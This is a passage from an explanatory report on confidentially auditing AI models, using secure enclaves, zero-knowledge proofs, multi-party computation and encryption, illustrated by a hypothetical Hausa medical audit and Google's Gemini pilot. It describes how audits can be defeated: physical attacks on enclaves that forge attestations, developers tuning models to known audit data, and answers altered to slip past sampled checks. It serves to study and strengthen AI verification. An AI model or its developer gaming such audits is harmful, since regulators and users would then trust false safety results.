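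Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Because the enclave had no GPU and limited memory, they compressed the weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Its rate of toxic answers was similar, at 2.4% compared with 2.6%. The attestation from the first step can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but it can't prove that both models would give the same medical advice in Hausa.

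They summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of inference on an ordinary CPU (a general-purpose processor) and 21.7 times that of inference on a GPU. But their price figures show that the second number compares the GPU with the *ordinary* CPU, not with the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, cost \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on the ordinary CPU and \$0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU.

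The enclave cost twice as much mainly because it needed a larger rented machine than the one it was compared with. Encryption accounted for little of the extra cost. With the same number of processor cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, handling 1.84 tokens per second against the ordinary machine's 2.04.

If each prompt and its answer in the Hausa audit came to 300 tokens, the audit would use 150,000 tokens. At the prototype's rates, it would cost about \$8.70 and take nearly 23 hours, while the GPU would finish in about 12 minutes for 18 cents. A charity could accept the prototype's cost and delay, but this model has only 8 billion weights. A leading commercial model would be far too large and slow for such a machine.

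### Enclaves on GPUs

A GPU is fast because it does the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which is most of what a language model requires. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. It has its own secret key and produces an attestation that the processor's enclave can combine with its own. Data travels encrypted between the two chips. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a system built on such GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

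Later measurements are much better than that, though they vary. Both OpenMined reports cite Nvidia's figure of under 5%, which they did not measure themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a single H100 processed 17.7% fewer tokens in one case and 21.1% fewer in another, and warns against assuming one fixed overhead for every model. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only 1 to 3% after careful configuration, but 30 to 40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lower figure may be optimistic. Even a 40% loss would only stretch a 12-minute test to about 20 minutes.

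Asad and Grunseid trace the overhead to two sources. Each instruction the processor gives the GPU adds a fixed amount, which matters less when the GPU handles many prompts together, as it could with the charity's 500. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also adds overhead, which grows when a model is spread over several of them.

The largest commercial models need many GPUs, often in more than one machine. Trask and colleagues say the next step for their system is to run on clusters of many machines, so a cheap test on one GPU does not show that the method works for a developer's biggest model. A cluster may also leak more information. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model.

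Because the computing takes so few resources, engineering becomes a larger share of the work. Researchers have tended to build a new protocol for each kind of audit and to work out again who trusts what whenever the parties change. *Cove* (2026) offers a set of reusable parts instead. Each part is a computation with its own attestation, and auditors can link several into longer processes involving several parties. For example, one part could run a confidential benchmark, and a later one could show users that the model answering them is the one that received that score.

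*Cove* describes three applications of increasing complexity:

- inference that comes with evidence about the model's capabilities
- confidential benchmarks with attested results
- "bilateral capability verification", in which two parties verify capabilities to each other

The working demonstration covers the second. Its code is public and runs on Intel TDX through dstack, a system for packaging software to run in enclaves. *Dstack* (2025) aims, among other things, to let the same package move between different makers' hardware, which would help parties who do not trust the same manufacturer. If tools like this mature, the Hausa charity could reuse a process that an earlier auditor had reviewed, and would mainly have to supply its prompts and scoring rules.

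### Who still has to be honest

An enclave audit leaves several parties in a position to spoil it:

- **The chip makers.** A test on a GPU normally involves two of them, Nvidia for the GPU and Intel or AMD for the processor. Gloria Z considers this the hardest problem to accept, since anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification keys could in principle produce a valid attestation for a machine that protects nothing.
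- **The cloud operator.** It has to keep intruders away from the hardware, and must not collude with the chip maker.
- **The attestation service.** Someone has to check the chip's signatures and certificates. As *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* explains, this can be a third party or the user. In OpenMined's 2024 trial it was Microsoft and Nvidia. In the Gemini pilot it was Google, which was also the developer and the cloud operator.
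- **The code reviewers.** They decide whether the source code and the allow-list are safe. If they miss a fault, data can escape from an enclave whose hardware is working perfectly.

The ministry also still relies on the charity to write a fair test. It relies on the developer to submit the same weights that the public product uses, unless that product runs in an enclave too.

A health ministry in Nigeria faces a further difficulty because Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google are all American companies. If the developer is American too, collusion is less remote than it would be among companies from different countries. The ministry can reduce its risk by having its own experts verify the attestation and review the code, but it has no comparable way to replace the chip makers.

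### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of enclaves, most seriously when they had physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used physical access to break enclaves on recent server processors from both Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPU enclaves, because those depend on the processor's enclave.

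The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel does not promise its product will resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. In December 2025, however, AMD began releasing fixes for another physical attack that it also considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

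A newer attack became public in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers from three European universities and Google carried it out with brief physical access, inexpensive equipment and control of the server's software. On Intel TDX, they could take over a protected virtual machine and forge attestations, while the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. A simple software update cannot remove the weakness because it is in the hardware. Both companies again replied that they do not promise to prevent physical attacks.

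Forged attestations are especially serious for an audit because they could lead the charity to send its prompts to an unprotected machine. After the 2025 research, Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates to limit the damage from forgeries produced in the researchers' demonstration. Anyone using old copies of the lists will still accept those forgeries, so both sides need to fetch fresh copies each time they check an attestation.

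An attacker can exploit other weaknesses without touching the machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that someone with administrator rights on the server could have used to interfere with an enclave, and AMD treated it as a fault to fix. In April 2026, researchers argued that a malicious cloud company could infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says in response that programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, so the code reviewers also need to check that the code follows it.

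Attestation also does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection that carries the data. None fully stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. This makes the physical attacks more worrying, because the charity could receive a valid report about the right software and still not know who has access to the hardware.

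How much this matters depends on the attacker. Gloria Z distinguishes a commercial operator that wants to cut corners from a state trying to evade an international treaty. In an ordinary data centre, locked cages and security cameras deter most people who might tamper with a server. A state could get physical access, pressure chip makers and spend years on the attack. Gloria Z judges today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable to such an attacker.

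The Hausa audit is closer to the commercial case, at least for the prompts, because few people would break into a data centre to steal 500 questions about medicines. The weights are far more valuable, and a developer would be right to worry about putting them in a building run by somebody it doesn't know. The charity's main concern is the developer, which has a reason to want the prompts and would also have physical access to the enclave if it were in the developer's own data centre. The chip makers' promises do not cover that situation, so the charity should insist on a data centre that the developer does not control.

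## What happened when this was tried on a company's model?

Google's 2026 pilot with a Gemini model did not meet that condition, since Google owned both the model and the data centre. But it went further than the 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, because the weights and prompts were real secrets.

### The 2024 rehearsal

The 2024 trial used only GPT-2 and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, so neither organisation had to decide whether to trust an enclave with something valuable. The trial could only test whether the two organisations could agree on what to run and then run it. The model produced answers inside the enclave, but the trial did not include scoring them.

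Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues set out to judge the trial by how much the participants trusted it, how easy it was to use, and how long each organisation took to get approvals. They published how long the joint session lasted but not how long the approvals took. For an organisation with lawyers and a security team, the approvals probably took longer than the session.

The trial also required each organisation to set up its own cluster of at least two servers and change its firewall so that the other parties could connect. A health charity with only a few laptops would struggle to do this.

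The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so neither side of the test controlled the machine. Both organisations could read all the code before approving it. This was unavoidable because the software could not yet hide a model's architecture. It did no harm with GPT-2, whose design is public, but the developer of a commercial model would have revealed its design to the evaluator. The team left this problem for later, along with tests on clusters of GPUs.

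### AVERI's test of Gemini

Google announced its pilot on 27 August 2026. Isaac and colleagues called it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, meaning that the evaluator never saw the weights and the developer never saw the prompts. The claim to be first is fairly narrow, because a medical project from MLCommons had already tested encrypted imaging models in the same Google Cloud service, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google's pilot was new in combining a large company's language model with another organisation's closed benchmark.

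The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded to make outside audits of AI developers normal practice. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts AVERI used. They refer to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and to the rules of version 1.4 in another, so readers cannot be sure which criteria AVERI applied.

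AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. This is encouraging for the Hausa charity, whose pharmacists would also need to mark answers outside the enclave. But AVERI's representatives also belonged to the MLCommons working groups that wrote the benchmark's hazard definitions and its rules for what counts as a violation. Their involvement gave Google no advantage, but a health ministry counting the independent parties behind a result should not treat AVERI and MLCommons as entirely separate.

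Google did not pay AVERI for the work, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which cites a public reply by Brundage. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers but accepts free API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined, whose PySyft software ran the procedure, acknowledges early funding from Google and long-term support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also one of AVERI's donors, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a Fortune article. The auditor and the software's maker therefore share a funder, though none of this suggests that anyone influenced the result. Trask and colleagues do not say who paid for the cloud machine.

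The pilot also evaluated only one model's answers to one set of prompts, which is much narrower than what AVERI means by an audit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against standards.

### Singapore's test

The second evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, whose test is the closest so far to an audit of local harm under these conditions. The institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

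The institute was a good choice for this. The Digital Trust Centre runs it in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, according to the institute's *About Us* page. It regularly checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. It also led the joint multilingual test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

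Trask and colleagues give only the general subject of the Singapore prompts. They do not report how many there were, which languages and kinds of harm they covered, who wrote them or who judged the answers, so nobody outside the project can tell how local the test was. The prompts might have tested Tamil, in which the safety filter WildGuard did so badly, or included questions that only someone who knew Singapore's laws and communities would think to ask. They might also have tested ordinary hazards with local place names.

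The pilot shows that a public body with local knowledge can test a foreign company's closed model without sending its prompts through the ordinary API. A small charity would start from a weaker position, because Singapore's institute has technical staff and the standing of a government, and Google already works with national safety institutes.

The parties' roles in the two trials compare as follows.

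| | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's test, 2026 | Singapore's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, commercial | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, commercial |
| Prompts | five rows of a public dataset | reserved AILuminate prompts | the institute's private set |
| Judge of the answers | none | AVERI's staff | not stated in the technical report |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google | Google |
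| Verifier of the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google | Google |
| Published scores | none | none | none |

### Why there are no scores

Neither Gemini test led to a published score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Such a report needs to be written carefully, because a detailed account of what went wrong could reveal a lot to the developer about the hidden prompts.

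The partners could reasonably say that they were testing a method and that a few numbers about an old model would have been of little use. MLCommons' rules may also have played a part, since they let others state a system's official AILuminate grade once MLCommons has published it, and AVERI's test with reserve prompts was not an official run. Those rules would not explain why Singapore's institute did not report its results, since it used its own prompts.

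The lack of results is still awkward, because Singapore's institute belongs to an international network on AI measurement that has published a series on good practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in that series by the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and use their results. A health ministry could learn from the Gemini pilot only that such a test is possible.

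Without publishing the secret prompts, the partners could have run some of AILuminate's public practice prompts through both the enclave and Google's ordinary API and compared the answers. A close match would have been some evidence that the enclave held the same model as the public product. Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues state flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report they co-authored contains admissions that make this less certain.

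For the allow-list check to cover all of Google's own code, Google's engineers would have had to rebuild the software that runs Gemini from open-source components. The project judged this too large a task, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew and accepted this, but Trask and colleagues do not say whether Singapore's institute did too.

The unchecked code mattered because it was part of the system that processed the prompts. Google's model server received them through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using the network. This is a sensible precaution, but it controls only that one route, and the evaluators could not rule out for themselves that the hidden code copied the prompts somewhere else.

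Another weakness was that outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system and check its hash for themselves, because each build requires private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the hashes that users should expect, and an outside party has validated the build process.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, instead of leaving each participant to verify it. Trask and colleagues admit that this placed more trust in Google.

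The technical report does not spell out that the need for collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker is reassuring only when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which had also developed the model and was the one party with an obvious reason to want the prompts. Because Google also verified the attestation, a dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's help. It could in principle have approved software that AVERI had never agreed to. Nvidia's attestation tools were also used, but evidence about the GPU would not have shown what Google's hidden code was doing.

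In this respect the 2024 rehearsal was better designed, because an outside company ran the cloud and both parties could read all the code. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets but had neither advantage.

There is no sign that Google tried to see the prompts. It had little reason to, because the model was already on sale and nobody was going to publish its score. So the pilot is weak evidence that the arrangement would work if a bad result could block a product or lose the company a government contract.

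The protection against accidents is more convincing, because encrypting the prompts before they reach the developer's systems makes them much less likely to end up in logs and then, by mistake, in training data. If a charity mainly fears careless contamination, even the pilot's imperfect arrangement would be a real improvement on the API, but it would not be enough if the charity suspects the developer of deliberate cheating.

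The pilot also does not show whether a developer would risk putting its weights in a data centre that someone else runs, because Google's model never left Google's own cloud. Developers that rent computers from a cloud company may be more willing, since they already trust an outside firm with their weights.

### A small model and a lot of paperwork

"Frontier-class" is a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google had called it the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available since July 2025, 13 months before the announcement. Testing it was a clear advance on testing GPT-2, but because its uncompressed weights ran on a single H100 GPU, the test avoided the difficulty of protecting a model spread over many machines.

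Trask and colleagues rely on Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the enclave's overhead, and they report neither the speed nor the total cost of the Gemini runs. The pilot therefore can't help settle the differences among other researchers' published overhead measurements.

Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck, as in 2024. They do not say how many hours or weeks these took, which would matter more to a charity than the speed of the GPU. The list of contributors gives a rough idea of the effort. The technical report has 30 authors from five organisations, half of the authors are affiliated with Google, and OpenMined separately thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff.

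A second evaluator could avoid repeating some of that work by reusing the contract and code review, if the developer had not changed its software since. The pilot's partners have not reported how much time Singapore's institute saved by going second. The procedure that Trask and colleagues now recommend also makes fewer technical demands on the evaluator, because each side needs only a Python session, a window for running short programs, instead of its own cluster of servers.

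They suggest Google Colab for this, which is a poor choice for testing a Google model because the prompts would be readable on Google's computers until the software encrypted them. The Hausa charity should prepare and encrypt its prompts on its own machine.

The charity could also hand some of the work to an auditor, as MLCommons did when it had AVERI encrypt its AILuminate prompts and judge the answers. An auditor with engineers could encrypt the charity's test and review the developer's code, while the pharmacists still marked the answers. The drawback is that one more organisation would hold a readable copy of the test.

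## Can cryptographic proofs replace trust in hardware?

In the Gemini pilot, Google's own services checked the evidence about what software was running, and the evaluators had to accept the result. A cryptographic proof would avoid this, because anyone can check it on their own computer without trusting a chip maker or a cloud company. Such proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. But they don't hide the charity's prompts from the developer. That takes other kinds of cryptography, which are harder to use and usually slower.

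### How a developer proves which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with certain secret weights gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the weights and that the developer cannot later match to different ones.
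2. The charity sends a prompt, and the developer runs the model on it.
3. The developer returns the answer with a proof, a file that it computes from the weights, the prompt, the answer and the steps in between.
4. The charity runs a checking program. If the answer came from other weights, or if someone changed it on the way, the check fails.

In symbols, let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $F$ the calculation that turns weights and a prompt into an answer. The charity can see $x$, $y$ and the commitment $C$. The developer proves that it knows weights $W$ and a secret random number $r$ for which

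$$C = \text{Commit}(W; r) \quad \text{and} \quad y = F(W, x).$$

The charity doesn't have the weights, so it can't rerun the model. It can still check the arithmetic, because most of a language model's work consists of long sums of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number, the developer replies with a simple polynomial, and the number of terms in question halves, until only one value is left to check. The checker accepts a false claim with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $d$ is the highest power in the polynomials and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the random numbers can take. For a sum of 4,096 products, $n = 12$ and $d = 2$. With about $2^{124}$ possible random numbers, the checker would accept a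 false sum less than once in $10^{35}$ attempts.

Some steps of a model are awkward to write as sums. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table that both sides fixed in advance.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. AI chips are fastest at approximate arithmetic on small numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger ones. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion values when a model with 32 billion weights processes a single text of 16,384 tokens.

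### The developer still reads the prompts

The developer runs the model, so it needs the prompt in readable form. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that can hide the prompt from an outside checker, but acknowledges that the provider still sees it, as it would through an ordinary API. A health ministry could then confirm an answer without reading the question, but the developer would see every question.

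Unlike testing through the API, a proof would assure the charity that the committed model wrote every answer, but the developer would still have the prompts on its computers. The first audit could still be valid, because the developer would have fixed its model before seeing the prompts and could not alter the answers. But it could train its next model on those prompts, so the charity would have to write 500 new ones for every audit, and the pharmacists' time might well cost more than the proofs. In an enclave, the charity could use the same prompts several times if nothing leaked.

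### How far the cost has fallen

zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole answers, but from much smaller models.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. The company built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

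Two other systems appeared at about the same time. Solberg's Sable produces proofs for longer texts but does not hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), proposes checking random parts of the computation.

| System | Model in the test | Hardware | Reported speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | one A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | proves one pass, with some steps approximated |
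| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | an ordinary server without a GPU | 86 tokens a minute | small models |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion active weights | one H100 GPU | 110 tokens a second | texts of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | one RTX 6000D GPU | 450 seconds for one proof | checks only a sample of the computation |

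These speeds are hard to compare because the systems prove different things, using different models and hardware. Solberg compares them roughly by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights in use. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight per token, and FlashProve took 0.56.

To see what this means for the Hausa audit, take all 600 prompts, with none set aside for practice, and allow 300 tokens for each prompt and its answer. Suppose the commercial model uses 100 billion weights for each token. The proving time is then

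$$T = 600 \times 300 \times 10^{11} \times c,$$

where $c$ is the time per weight and token. At zkLLM's rate this comes to about 543,600 seconds, or 6.3 days on one GPU. At FlashProve's rate it comes to 10,080 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Solberg gives a rental price of \$2.50 an hour for the GPU in the Sable tests, and at that price 2.8 hours would cost \$7. An H100 may cost more.

Better cryptography explains only part of this 54-fold improvement. FlashProve ran on an H100, a newer and faster chip than zkLLM's A100. It also worked on windows of 1,024 tokens, while zkLLM's had 2,048, and the work of relating each token to earlier ones grows faster than the length of the text. FlashProve gets its best rate by proving 24 requests together, in about nine seconds each. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method. An audit could use full batches,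 since the charity has all its prompts ready.

The 2.8 hours also exclude the commitment to the weights, which took 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick and then covered about 16 million requests. The example depends on FlashProve's rate holding for a model with six times as many active weights as the one tested.

Even so, proofs now look practical for an audit, though not for every answer a chatbot gives. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text. Each proof is about 19 MB, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds. If each of the 600 prompts had its own proof, the ministry would download about 11 GB and could check everything in three and a half hours without a GPU.

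FlashProve's competitors vary widely in speed. According to Infobae, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

### What these proofs leave out

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after the text so far, so it would be almost useless for checking a paragraph of medical advice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but it also accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the setting made no measurable difference to the speed.

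The optional setting has to be more lenient because FlashProve's proofs cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at each step, and the result can vary with the software and with how many requests the machine handles together. One changed token can change everything after it. A proof requires a single correct result, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. When Anthropic's researchers compared 192 answers from the floating-point model with the whole-number version's first choices, none matched at every token.

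In Solberg's test, converting Qwen2.5 changed the model's first choice at 13.7% of positions in a text and lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 83.2% to 81.8%. We can't infer from this small average loss how often either version would give a dangerous dose in Hausa. The developer could remove doubt about differences between the versions by selling the converted one. This may be practical, because Solberg's converted model generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version when handling 32 requests together.

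FlashProve has other limits. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and always picks the most likely token, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security, but Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Ticong describes the release as an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it with its commercial Claude models.

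Sable covers whole answers, including random choices, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. One audit of 600 prompts would be far below that number, but about 33 such audits would reach it. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are already public.

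Song's system avoids the conversion by leaving the developer's normal service unchanged. The developer records what the model did, commits to the record, and then proves that a random sample of the steps was correct. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. At the default settings, the system guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, is wrong.

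This is a reasonable way to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, since nearly all of the computation would then be wrong. It is poorly suited to a safety audit, because a developer that wanted to look safe could run the full computation and then change one number in the answer, turning a dangerous dose into a harmless one. Song explicitly leaves such small changes outside the guarantee. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times as expensive. Even then, one altered number in a 200-token answer would be well within the limit.

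Song also timed the proofs on a very small model. A larger test used a model with 30 billion weights, but those weights were public. Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that the timed version keeps weights secret.

### When a valid proof certifies a bad model

A certificate can mislead even when the proof behind it is correct. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied how a dishonest developer could exploit knowing the audit data before committing to a model. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, because the committed model did achieve that score during the audit. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not detect the cheating.

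Luck and colleagues then examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the judgement is conditional, because the papers describe audits with public datasets but do not say exactly when the developer sees the data. The experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy in training, so they do not show how dangerous a chatbot could be while passing a medical test. But the weakness is in the choice of test data, so an enclave would certify the same misleading score.

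The remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. To do this, the developer commits to its model before the auditor draws the questions. Luck and colleagues prove that, under their protocol, a model that passes also has the certified property on fresh data, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

The Hausa charity should therefore release nothing from its hidden set until it has the developer's commitment. It can still release the 100 practice prompts in advance, but the hidden prompts need to differ enough from them. If the charity made both sets from the same few templates, changing only the name of the medicine, the developer could guess most of the test.

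Luck and colleagues also think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses questions after the developer has learned a substantial part of them. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer learns all the questions during the first audit.

### Computing on hidden prompts

Secure multi-party computation could keep both the prompts and the weights secret without an enclave. Each side splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other. The developer splits a weight $w$ into $w = w_1 + w_2$, and the charity splits a number $x$ from its prompt into $x = x_1 + x_2$, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size. The charity holds $w_1$ and $x_1$, and the developer holds $w_2$ and $x_2$. Neither can work out the other's secret from a single share.

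Adding is easy, because each side adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder:

$$wx = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_1x_2 + w_2x_1.$$

Each side can calculate one of the first two terms alone. The last two combine numbers held by different sides, so the two computers have to exchange disguised messages to get shares of the result. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so the computers have to exchange an enormous amount of data, even with methods that handle many multiplications at once.

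In *TRUCE* (2024), Rajore, Chandran and colleagues measured this at Microsoft Research India, two years before the Gemini pilot. Their platform lets the owners of a model and a benchmark choose among five arrangements: trusting the model's owner, trusting the benchmark's owner, trusting a third party, using an enclave, or using multi-party computation. They tested it with public models and datasets on H100 GPUs.

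One test question for a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took 0.053 seconds on a trusted third party's machine and 0.054 seconds in an enclave. With multi-party computation it took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long, and the two computers exchanged about 39 GB of data. Airavata, an Indian model for Hindi, needed 12.2 seconds and about 15 GB per question with multi-party computation.

At the Llama rate, the charity's 600 prompts would take about two hours and generate 23 terabytes of traffic over the connection Rajore and colleagues had between their machines, which ran at 24 gigabits per second. Over an office line of 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take about three weeks. The charity could rent a computer with a faster connection, but the company that owned it might be able to read the prompts. These estimates are optimistic for a commercial chatbot, because the model was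 small and the timed samples were only 100 tokens long.

TRUCE's multi-party method requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. It also assumes that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, but the charity wants protection because the developer might not. Rajore and colleagues point to stricter methods that don't assume faithful execution, but say that the most efficient systems usually do.

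Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide the prompts. The charity encrypts them with a key that only it holds, and the developer runs the model on the encrypted text to produce an encrypted answer that only the charity can read. The weights never leave the developer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead of both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation as significant, and attributes much of the overhead of multi-party computation to communication.

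Wang points out that neither of these methods alone gives the ministry evidence about which model ran. A developer could use a safer model for the audit, and the encryption would still hide the prompts. The audit would also need a commitment and a proof, which would add overhead.

Methods that need less computation exist for models whose weights are public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how a user can send private prompts to someone else's server and verify the answers. In *Maverick*'s verification-only mode, the server does no work beyond running the model. But for Llama 4, the user has to store 3.3 GB of data, including the table that turns tokens into numbers, which is part of the weights. A developer with a closed model would probably refuse to share this table.

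The methods compare as follows for the Hausa audit.

| Method | Are the weights secret? | Are the prompts secret from the developer? | Is the score sound? | Cost | Who or what still needs trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | yes, if the hardware and code are secure | yes, on the same condition | attestation shows which software ran | 1 to 40% less speed on a recent GPU | the chip makers, cloud operator and code reviewers |
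| Zero-knowledge proof | yes, though the architecture may not be | no | the proof ties each answer to the committed weights | 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve | the proof software, and the charity's marking |
| Multi-party computation | yes, but not the architecture in TRUCE | yes | only if both sides follow the protocol | about 230 times as long in TRUCE, with 39 GB of traffic per question | both sides, unless they use a stricter method |
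| Homomorphic encryption | yes | yes | no evidence of which model ran | large, but without a comparable figure | the developer, for running the right model |

A developer could also produce a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. The enclave would hide the prompts, and the proof would tie the answers to the committed weights. An attacker who broke the hardware or forged its attestation could still expose the prompts and weights, but could not pass off another model's answers as valid. FlashProve runs on one GPU with about 290 GB of ordinary memory, so a large confidential virtual machine might have room for it. The audit would take the 2.8 hours of the earlier example plus the enclave's overhead, a reasonable wait if a ministry intends to act on the score.

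## Can a local organisation share its benchmark safely?

Even a proof made inside an enclave protects the charity's prompts only during the test. The charity also has to decide who may hold a copy beforehand and what to tell the developer afterwards, and check whether the people behind the prompts have agreed to the testing and sharing.

Four different things can go wrong:

- Contamination, which often happens by accident, makes the score misleading.
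- Deliberate tuning means that a developer raises its score without making the product safer to the same degree. It may not need to read the prompts for this if it knows the subject and sees enough results.
- Exposure harms people directly. A prompt taken from a real patient's question about HIV medicine, with the name of her village in it, is dangerous in the hands of anyone outside the charity.
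- Loss of control means that others use a community's material in ways it never accepted. A company might build a commercial Hausa health dataset from the prompts, for instance, even though the test still works and nobody is identifiable.

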